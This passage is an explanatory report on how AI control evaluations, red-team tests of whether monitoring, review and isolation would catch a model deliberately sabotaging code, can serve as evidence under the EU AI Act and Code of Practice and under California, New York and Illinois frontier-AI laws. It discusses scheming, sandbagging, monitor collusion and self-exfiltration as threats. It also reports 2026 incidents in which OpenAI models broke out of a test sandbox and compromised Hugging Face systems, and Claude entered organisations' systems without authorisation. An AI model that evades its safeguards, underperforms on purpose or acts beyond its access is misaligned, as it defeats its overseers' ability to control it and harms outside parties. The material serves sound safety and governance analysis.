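# Using AI control evaluations as evidence under frontier AI laws

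## What control evaluations are and which laws could use them

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an artificial intelligence (AI) model would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to defeat them. Evaluators assume that the model might work against its developer. The safeguards are measures the developer puts in place, such as monitoring, access limits, isolation and human review.

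Control evaluations come from technical research on AI safety. They now matter legally because the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most serious risks of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. None of the four laws specifically requires a control evaluation, but each requires developers to reduce those risks or at least explain publicly how they handle them. Control evaluations produce evidence about how developers handle these risks. How much this evidence helps a developer comply depends on what the evaluation measures and what kind of duty the law imposes.

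### Testing for sabotage

Suppose a developer lets one of its own models write code in the company's systems, such as the scripts that train the model's successor and the tools that guard customer data. Engineers review some of the work, software monitors the rest, and the model can access only some parts of the system. A control evaluation tests whether these safeguards would catch sabotage before it did damage if the model set out to sabotage the code and hide it. Ordinary software testing, by contrast, is meant to find honest mistakes.

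The developer begins by writing down the outcome it will not accept. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats this definition as crucial to any argument for safety through control. "Sabotage" alone is too vague. A better definition is "a change that switches off security logging reaches the live system, and no reviewer has noticed what it does", because two people can check the records afterwards and agree on whether it happened.

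A test team then makes the model attempt that outcome. The Google DeepMind paper describes a human red team (testers who play the adversary) that takes control of every untrusted model in the scenario and tries to cause a violation. The team supplies the bad intent itself rather than waiting to see whether the model misbehaves on its own, and it tries to make its attempts as good as those a capable and determined model could make.

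During the attempts, the safeguards run as they would in normal work. The attempts should be mixed in with honest tasks, because a reviewer who knows that every item is an attack will do better than they would in normal work.

The miss rate is the share of attempts that the safeguards fail to stop or catch in time. For example, if a team made 200 attempts and 6 got through, the miss rate would be 3%. An attempt that does its damage overnight counts as a miss if the alert only reaches an engineer in the morning.

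### Capability, propensity and control

Developers already run two other kinds of test on their models. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do when it has the choice. In the coding case, a capability evaluation would show whether the model could write a flaw that a competent reviewer would miss, and a propensity evaluation would show whether it ever does so when given the chance. Only a control evaluation would show whether the company would catch the flaw.

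A little probability makes the division exact. Researchers use the word "scheming" for a model that covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The chance of harm by that route is a product of three factors, in which the upright bar means "given that":

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a conceptual paper, bases different safety arguments on different factors. An argument from alignment uses propensity evaluations to show that the middle factor is low. An argument from control makes no claim about the model's intentions. It holds that the last factor is low because the safeguards would prevent the unacceptable outcome even if the model tried to cause it. Capability evaluations can support a low value for the first factor, and also for the last, by showing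 that the model is too weak to cause catastrophic harm even without safeguards. That argument from weakness no longer works once a model is strong enough to cause such harm, and at that point the Google DeepMind paper turns to control.

Control evaluations appeal to developers because they can be run without knowing what goals a model has. Evidence about models' goals is uneven. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that behavioural tests of deception gave the most robust evidence among the evaluations it assessed, whereas memorisation made tests of a model's self-knowledge, such as its awareness of its situation, harder to interpret. A model may also behave well in a propensity evaluation because it recognises that it is being tested, but this is much less of a concern in a control evaluation, where the testers supply the harmful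 intent.

It does not vanish, though, because a red team usually relies on the model to produce at least some of the attempts. A model that deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging") would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The control argument in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* therefore requires that the testers have drawn out the model's real abilities. It also assumes that the red team is better at subverting the safeguards than the model would be. A developer can hardly defend that assumption without knowing how capable the model is, so a control evaluation depends on capability evaluations and cannot replace them.

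### One model in one setting

Because of the same assumptions, a miss rate applies only to one model in one setting. If the developer switches to a stronger model, the red team may no longer be the better adversary, in which case the old rate understates the danger. If the developer gives the same model access to another part of its systems, outcomes that nobody named or tested become possible. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that the argument also requires that the safeguards stay effective for as long as the model is in use and that nobody tampers with or steals its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A stolen copy runs without the developer's safeguards, so a 3% miss rate measured with them in place doesn't predict what it will do.

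Replacing a safeguard can matter as much as replacing the model. Many developers would want one AI model to monitor another, because people cannot read all of its outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases its most straightforward control argument on a monitoring system that checks every output, but warns that a misaligned monitor could collude with the model it watches. A developer that replaces its monitor therefore needs further argument to show that an earlier result still holds.

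Control evaluations can also differ too much from real work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* concluded that overly synthetic and simplistic simulations do not reliably predict behaviour in deployment. This conclusion applies only partly to control evaluations, because it concerns how models behave, and the red team decides much of that. But it does apply to the safeguards. For example, reviewers who check ten tidy files in a test may perform differently when they have four hundred untidy ones and a release deadline.

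The invented result above therefore supports only the claim that these safeguards missed 6 of 200 attempts by this team, with this version of the model and this access. Any wider claim needs reasons that the test does not provide.

Both technical papers credit the method to Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who developed it at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, in work first published in 2023. The wider approach is called AI control. Google DeepMind's paper calls it promising and lists it among several ways to argue that a model is safe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* also lists it alongside the arguments from inability and alignment.

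### Four laws

Lawmakers share this concern. The EU's Code of Practice, a document that helps providers comply with the AI Act, covers "loss of control", which it defines as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes that definition next to the one in the International AI Safety Report, which describes systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Code's definition is broader because it includes cases where people lose the ability to reliably direct a model for a while and then recover it. The American statutes count a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the routes to catastrophic risk.

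In the EU, the AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of "general-purpose models with systemic risk", its class for the most capable ones. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it (European Commission, *Article 51*, version consolidated on 27 July 2026). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Act presumes such capabilities once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and that a provider may contest the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. Article 55 sets the additional duties. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these providers' obligations as notification, risk assessment and mitigation, and incident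 reporting. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers can show compliance through a code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate, or by "alternative adequate means". The code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, covers systemic risk.

California acted first among the American states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that late amendments brought the act closer to California's, though some provisions still differ. Illinois became the third state when its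 governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

| Law | Who it covers | Supervising body | Date of effect | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumption above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold) | AI Office of the European Commission | 2 August 2025 | Assess and mitigate systemic risk; the Code is one way to show compliance |
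| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework duty only above $500 million in annual revenue | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues for penalties | 1 January 2026 | Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues for penalties | 1 January 2027 | Publish a detailed framework and comply with it |
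| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Publish a framework, comply with it and retain an independent auditor every year |

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonised and as a national standard in practice, whereas Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first reading is more accurate for control evaluations. All three statutes require a large developer's framework to address the same ten subjects, in nearly the same words. All three also define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than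 $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The laws differ more in checking and enforcement, especially in the Illinois audit.

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's presumption but outside all three state laws. The state totals include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the states' threshold after its first training run. The revenue threshold applies to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer below it does not need a framework, but must still publish basic information about each new model it releases and report critical safety incidents. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee records that the figure in SB 53 was raised from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition.

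The laws also differ on internal use, as in the coding case, where a model writes code only inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers such use at all. The state laws expressly name internal use as a subject of the framework.

### Duties to manage risk and duties to disclose

The laws differ more fundamentally in what a developer must do about a bad result. EU law requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. A provider that has signed the Code and relies on it (a "signatory") must justify to the AI Office, in a Model Report, its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The regulator therefore judges the quality of the safeguards, among other things.

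California and New York mainly require a developer to publish its method and follow it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including mitigations and the use of third parties to assess whether mitigations work. The list doesn't set a test method or a limit on the remaining risk. The legislature said it intended "to create more transparency", and added only that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

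Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, not just disclose them. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. A developer that publishes its method can therefore be penalized for not following it, which gives it a reason to commit to little.

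The earlier result of 6 misses in 200 attempts would have different consequences in the EU and California, assuming the law in each place covers the model and its use. In the EU, the provider must decide whether a 3% miss rate leaves an acceptable risk, improve the safeguards if it does not, and be ready to defend the decision. In California, the consequences depend on what the developer published. If the developer promised in its framework to achieve a miss rate below 1% before the model works on the company's code, going ahead is a violation. If the framework describes monitoring and review only in general terms, going ahead may not be a violation, but the developer still must not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

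New York's RAISE Act goes a little further towards setting substantive requirements. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The new office can also make rules, though the additional requirements that the act expressly invites it to consider concern reporting and publication. On 15 May 2026 Senator Gounardes introduced a bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), to require minimum standards for frameworks, which suggests that the RAISE Act does not already set them.

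Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an outside auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute's framework and transparency requirements. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company whose safeguards miss a lot, if the company had not promised better safeguards and had described its method truthfully.

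## Where control evaluations fit in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure. INNOQ's *Article 55*, a plain-language guide to the provision, describes the evaluation duty as adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Control evaluations are also a form of adversarial testing, so they have at least some basis in the Act.

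Control evaluations fit Article 55 of the Act imperfectly. The article requires providers to follow "standardised protocols" and carry out adversarial testing of the model itself. A control evaluation tests the safeguards instead, and the method is too new to have an established protocol. Control evaluations fit better under the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, since a provider that claims to have mitigated a risk needs evidence that the mitigation works.

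Article 55 does not name loss of control, but Recital 110 of the Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention, together with models that copy themselves or train other models. It also links systemic risk to a model's autonomy and access to tools, both of which evaluators must specify before a control evaluation begins. Recitals guide how an EU law is interpreted but create no duties of their own. Under the Act alone, a provider may therefore use a control evaluation to meet its evaluation and mitigation duties, but is not expressly required to.

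### The Code, clause by clause

The Code breaks these duties into ten commitments, with detailed measures under each, and has four appendices. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text, and no clause in it mentions control evaluations by name. A clause can still require one, if a signatory could not meet it without a control evaluation or an equivalent test. It can permit one, if the result would count but so would other methods. Or it may not exclude one, because it sets no test at all.

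| Clause of the Code | Subject | Bearing on control evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.4, with Measure 2.1 | Loss of control as a risk that every signatory must identify | Does not exclude |
| Appendix 1.3 | Sources of risk, including the capability to evade human oversight | Does not exclude |
| Measure 3.2 | Methods of model evaluation | Permits |
| Measure 5.1 | Safety mitigations that withstand adversarial pressure | Permits |
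| Appendix 3.3 | Testing whether safety mitigations work | Requires, if the finding that loss-of-control risk is acceptable depends on safeguards the model could try to defeat |
| Appendices 4.4 and 4.5 | Security against insiders, including AI models | Permits, as a way to validate safeguards that the Code does require |

Appendix 1.4 lists four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must identify all four, even if its own search for risks does not find them, and under Measure 2.2 it must develop scenarios in which each could occur. It therefore cannot leave out loss of control on the grounds that the model has behaved well so far. When the Commission's enforcement powers began, it named loss of control among the risks that providers of the most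 advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Code's definition of loss of control also lists possible causes, including deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". A model that writes the training scripts for its successor could fall under that wording. But Appendix 1.4 specifies only what signatories must assess, so a provider could rely on capability evaluations alone if they showed that the model was too weak to cause such harm.

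Appendix 1.3 lists potential sources of risk for signatories to consider. The model capabilities it lists include evading human oversight and knowing when an evaluation is under way. The propensities include "colluding" with other AI models, a concern Google DeepMind's researchers raised about using one model to monitor another. The appendix also covers the model's setting, including the tools it can reach, the level of human oversight, and poor infrastructure security. A signatory can cite these entries to explain why it chose a particular scenario for a control evaluation, but the appendix does not include test methods.

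Measure 3.2 requires signatories to run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Its examples of methods include red-teaming, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers give a bad trait in order to study it. Control evaluations are not among the examples, but this does not matter much because the list is not exhaustive.

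Of the terms in Measure 3.2, "effects" best describes what a control evaluation measures, though the fit is not obvious. The evaluation tests what happens when the model attempts a harmful action within a given set of safeguards, and the resulting miss rate describes neither what the model can do nor what it tends to do. Affordances are also relevant because they are the opportunities a setting gives the model. The glossary supports a broad reading because it defines a model evaluation as a risk assessment technique for use at any stage of the assessment, including the final decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

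Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It gives eight examples, including monitoring a model's outputs and widening access in stages. The last covers emerging mitigations, such as "defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations". This is the closest the Code comes to describing AI control, and it shows that the drafters had considered a model that works against its own safeguards. Signatories do not have to adopt such a defence, because it is only an example, but any that do must make it robust and would need a way to check that it is.

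### When acceptance rests on safeguards

The case for a legal requirement depends mostly on Appendix 3.3, which requires signatories to use their model evaluations to test how well their safety mitigations work. The more a signatory's finding of acceptable risk depends on a specific mitigation, the greater the "breadth and depth" of that testing must be.

A simplified version of this rule would require a provider to test its safeguards if it relies on them, but not if it relies on its model's incapability. For example, two developers might each let a model write internal code. The first has capability evaluations showing that its model cannot write a flaw that a competent reviewer would miss. The second has a stronger model and accepts the risk because software monitors every change and engineers review the sensitive ones. Under the simplified rule, only the second developer would have to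 test its monitoring and review.

The rule is well supported for that developer. Under Appendix 3.3, the developer must take into account how far its mitigations work as planned, how far they "are or have been circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", and how likely their effectiveness is to change. If the risk is that the model will sabotage code, a test cannot show how far the mitigations can be subverted unless someone tries to get sabotage past the reviewers.

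Instead of running a control evaluation, the developer could save money by running its monitor over records of past misbehaviour, or by asking engineers to analyse the design on paper. But a model that produced those records may not have been trying to beat this monitor, and a paper analysis does not show how tired reviewers behave. Appendix 3.3 calls for "at least state-of-the-art techniques", so either substitute would be hard to defend on its own. A developer in this position needs a control evaluation or an equivalent test under another name.

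The simple rule is slightly too generous to the developer with the weaker model. Appendix 3.3 applies to every signatory's safety mitigations, and how much a developer relies on them affects only how broad and deep the assessment must be. If this developer has installed a monitor as an extra precaution, a light check that the monitor works may be enough, but the clause does not exempt it from assessment. Measure 1.2 also requires lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points throughout a model's life, for example when its training compute or its access to tools grows. If one of them shows that the model can write a flaw reviewers would miss, the developer's argument will depend on its safeguards, and it will then need a control evaluation.

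The rule also leaves a gap for providers that rely on neither safeguards nor incapability. Such a provider would argue that it has trained its model to behave well, so the model would not attempt sabotage even if it could. Measure 5.1 counts changes to a model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse certain requests, as safety mitigations. Appendix 3.3 therefore applies to the training, but the matching test is a propensity evaluation combined with attempts to break the trained behaviour. The clause does not require this provider to test a monitor in depth if its argument does not depend on that monitor.

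This is the broadest way for a provider to avoid a control evaluation under the Code. The AI Office could object only by questioning the evidence about the model's behaviour. It would have some basis for doing so, because the glossary's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. Even so, the office would be asking for better evidence about the model, which the provider could supply instead of a miss rate.

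The word "specific" in Appendix 3.3 also affects what evaluators need to record. Suppose that in the invented test of 200 attempts, the monitor stopped 190 and human reviewers caught 4 of the remaining 10. The combined miss rate is only 3%, but the reviewers missed 6 of the 10 attempts that reached them. If the developer's argument relies mainly on human review, the combined figure is poor support for it, and the evaluators should have recorded which safeguard stopped each attempt.

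### AI models as insiders

Appendix 3.3 covers only safety mitigations. Under the Code, some safeguards in a typical control evaluation, notably isolation, are security mitigations, which fall under Commitment 6 and Appendix 4. A compliance lead who files the whole evaluation under Appendix 3.3 may therefore leave part of it without a legal basis.

The security clauses explicitly cover misbehaving models. The glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a Security Goal that specifies the threats its security must withstand, including insider threats. Appendix 4.4 requires protection against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights out of the developer's secure storage.

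Appendix 4.4 pairs each objective with a listed measure. Some measures, such as background checks and staff training, deal with people. The listed measure for self-exfiltration is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the one for sabotage of "model training and use" is checking the training data for tampering. In the coding case, that check would catch only some of the possible sabotage, since a model could also alter the training scripts or the tools that guard customer data. But the stated objective is to reduce the risk of sabotage, and Measure 6.2 allows a signatory to replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so monitoring and code review could be used instead.

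Appendix 4.5 requires signatories to obtain assurance that their security mitigations meet the Security Goal. For insider threats, the listed method is "periodic personnel integrity testing". This makes sense for employees, but it cannot show whether a sandbox would contain a model that tries to escape. A control evaluation is the obvious counterpart for AI insiders, and Measure 6.2 again leaves room for it. If a signatory's Security Goal names AI models, testing only people seems to validate only part of that goal. The signatory would then have a duty to validate its safeguards against AI models somehow, but the Code does not prescribe a control evaluation for this.

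Commitment 6 has a large exception for models whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than a free one. It makes less sense for sabotage, because the damage depends on what the model can access inside the company, and a weaker model with permission to change live security tools could do more harm than a stronger one without it.

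The exemption has limited effect because it removes only the security duties. The signatory must still assess the risk of loss of control, and Appendix 3.3 still applies to monitoring, human review and other safety mitigations. Developers of leading models will also rarely qualify for the exemption. A signatory further behind may qualify, in which case it should justify its control evaluation under Appendix 3.3 without relying on the insider clauses.

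### Objections to this reading

A lawyer for a provider could object that the Code regulates models, whereas a control evaluation tests a whole system, including its monitors, review queues and access permissions. Recital (b) of the Code begins by recognising that the chapter is relevant only to providers of these models "and not AI systems". On this view, a signatory has evaluated its model once it knows what the model can do and tends to do, and whoever builds products with the model is responsible for the rest.

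The objection fails for systems that the signatory runs itself, including an internal coding tool. Recital (b) goes on to state that risk assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture and other software around the model, because these can affect "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations". Measure 3.5 similarly requires a signatory that builds its model into its own AI systems to monitor the model as part of those systems.

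It applies more strongly to customers' systems. A bank that builds an agent on the model chooses the agent's permissions and reviewers. The provider could reasonably test a typical configuration, but it cannot test every customer's, and the miss rate it measured would not apply to a bank with weaker review.

A provider could also object that the Code requires it to test its safeguards only against human attackers. Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3 both illustrate adversarial pressure with "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", which people carry out by retraining a model or prompting it to break its rules.

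The examples suggest that the drafters were thinking first of misuse, but they are only examples, and recital (i) calls for "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation". Human attackers are the right opponents to test against for a risk such as help with biological weapons, but for loss of control the opponent is the model. The Code addresses this opponent elsewhere, in the last example in Measure 5.1 and in the insider clauses. A signatory that tested only jailbreaks would have strong evidence about misuse but almost none about sabotage by its own model, so it would struggle to show that it had tested its safeguards as deeply as its argument required.

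Where the Code requires the state of the art, a provider cannot excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors do no better. The glossary defines "best practice" by what providers of these models accept, but "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". Providers would therefore have a weak defence if they argued that control evaluations are too new to be compulsory because the industry has not accepted them as normal practice.

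The definition does not specify which method is at the forefront, and control is only one of several ways to argue that a model is safe, so a provider could choose another in good faith. Recital (a) also accepts a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The provider needs to record its reasons, because Measure 10.1 requires it to be able to justify the practice it relied on if the AI Office asks. A comparison showing that another method tests the same safeguards equally well would be a much stronger justification than the fact that no other provider runs control evaluations.

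### Models used only inside the company

It is much less certain whether these duties reach a model that its developer uses only internally, and both sides can cite the Act.

The argument against coverage is that the Act regulates only models that a provider places on the EU market, as explained in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write training scripts could fairly call this research.

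The word "development" in Article 55(1)(b) suggests that providers must consider risks that arise before release, since it would otherwise add little. According to Recital 110, systemic risks can arise along a model's entire lifecycle. The Code goes further. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable, and the glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors".

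These passages prove less than they seem to, because the Code is a way to show compliance with Article 55 and cannot extend the article to models that the Act leaves out. The word "development" can also be read as requiring a provider that releases a model to account for risks that arose while building it, without creating obligations for models the provider never releases.

A third argument for coverage depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, relies on recital 97 of the Act to state that a provider also places a model on the market when it integrates the model into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. Purely internal processes are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for third parties, do not affect people's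 rights, and do not use a model with systemic risk. The most capable models automatically fail the last condition. On this argument, a company that puts an internal coding tool into service with such a model has placed the model on the market, even if no customer ever sees the tool.

The European Commission's later FAQ also extends providers' duties to models used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union. In the coding case, the tools that guard customer data support a service that outsiders use, so there is a good argument that the duties apply. Training scripts for a future model look more like research, and the argument for the exclusion in Article 2(8) is strongest there. Since recitals cannot override articles, a developer whose unreleased model is used only for research has a serious argument that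 Article 55 does not yet apply. That argument is unavailable once the developer has released the model, because the Act then covers the model and the Code covers a signatory's own use of it.

Incidents during model testing in the summer of 2026 made the question urgent. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that OpenAI models bypassed the protections of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had entered three organisations' systems without authorisation after a misconfiguration at a testing partner gave it real internet access. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

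Lawyers quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) think the Act may not cover testing, because of its research exemption. European officials disagree, but their positions differ. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has maintained that the rules cover a model's lifecycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A Commission official took a narrower position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if the model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

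The official's position is a compromise that is not easy to derive from the text. If an unreleased model falls outside the Act because nobody has placed it on the market, it is unclear why its escape should count as placing it there. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a different theory from the sources of a Bloomberg report, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during the companies' internal research. This theory fits the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b) better, but it conflicts directly with the research exclusion.

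The official's position offers little reassurance to a developer deciding whether to run a control evaluation. Under that position, the Act would apply once the safeguards fail, when it is too late to produce evidence that the developer had tested them. A developer that waits for legal certainty may have no test results to show when it has to explain an escape.

Even where the Code applies, its timetable leaves a gap for internal use. A signatory must complete the full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market. The lighter evaluations that Measure 1.2 requires earlier in development need not follow Appendix 3, which contains the duty to test safeguards. A model could therefore write code inside the company for months while its developer ran only light, automated checks. However, Measure 4.2 allows development or use to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and a signatory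 can hardly justify that conclusion without evidence about safeguards it already depends on. The Code sets no deadline for that evidence, but a careful signatory would run the control evaluation before giving the model access to sensitive systems.

### Providers that have not signed

Signing the Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

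The four duties in Article 55(1) bind every provider, whether or not it follows a code or standard. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that complies with such a standard would be legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission" (*Article 55*, Future of Life Institute copy).

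A non-signatory therefore has more freedom over its method and more to explain. It does not have to show that a control evaluation satisfies Appendix 3.3, but it must show from first principles that its approach adequately assesses and mitigates systemic risk. In practice, the Code is likely to remain the yardstick. Mätzler, who has represented GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects them to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. A non-signatory that relies on safeguards would be wise to prepare the same evidence as a signatory and to explain each departure from the Code.

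Under the Code's objectives, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could follow Appendix 3.3 fully and still face questions under Article 55 if its safeguards proved inadequate.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can use Article 91 to request documents and other information that a provider needs to demonstrate compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever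 is higher.

Under Article 92, an AI Office official who doubted a reported miss rate would have a legal route to testing the model. To repeat the control evaluation, the office would also need the developer's monitors, its access settings and perhaps its reviewers, as well as people to run the attempts. The office's resources are modest. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. A year earlier, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site.

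The office used its new power within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set concerned security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55. Accounts of the scale differ. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received a separate set of requests about training data and copyright, whereas Arab48 describes replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. The Commission has not published the list of recipients.

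The Commission's public statements soon became sharper. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded to the OpenAI incidents by saying that the Act was "fully enforced". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

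That question is very close to a request for a control evaluation. A provider could answer it by describing its sandbox, but the summer's incidents showed why that may not satisfy the office. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to be isolated, and the models found a way out. The Anthropic incidents suggest that evaluators also have to test the environment the model will actually run in. If a partner has configured it wrongly, a control evaluation of the environment as designed would miss the fault.

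Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests, according to Euronews as relayed by Constantin. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how each developer had changed its risk assessments since. It received the replies on 24 November, KultureGeek reports.

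By early December the Commission had not opened a formal case or fined or otherwise penalized either company over the incidents. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open investigations in December or January, but according to Newsit, a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. No decision in these cases had settled how much testing Appendix 3.3 requires, or whether Article 55 applies to a model that its developer has not released.

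## Where they fit in California's and New York's frontier-model laws

The AI Act may not cover a model that its developer never releases, but California's SB 53 does. It applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A developer that uses its model only to write code inside the company can therefore have duties under the law before any customer has used the model.

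California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require a developer to publish its method and follow it, so a control evaluation's legal force in both states comes mostly from the developer's own promises and claims.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added a new chapter to the state's Business and Professions Code, and most of the duties in it depend on the term "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition combines the harm threshold that the three state laws share (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage) with three kinds of conduct. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

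- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

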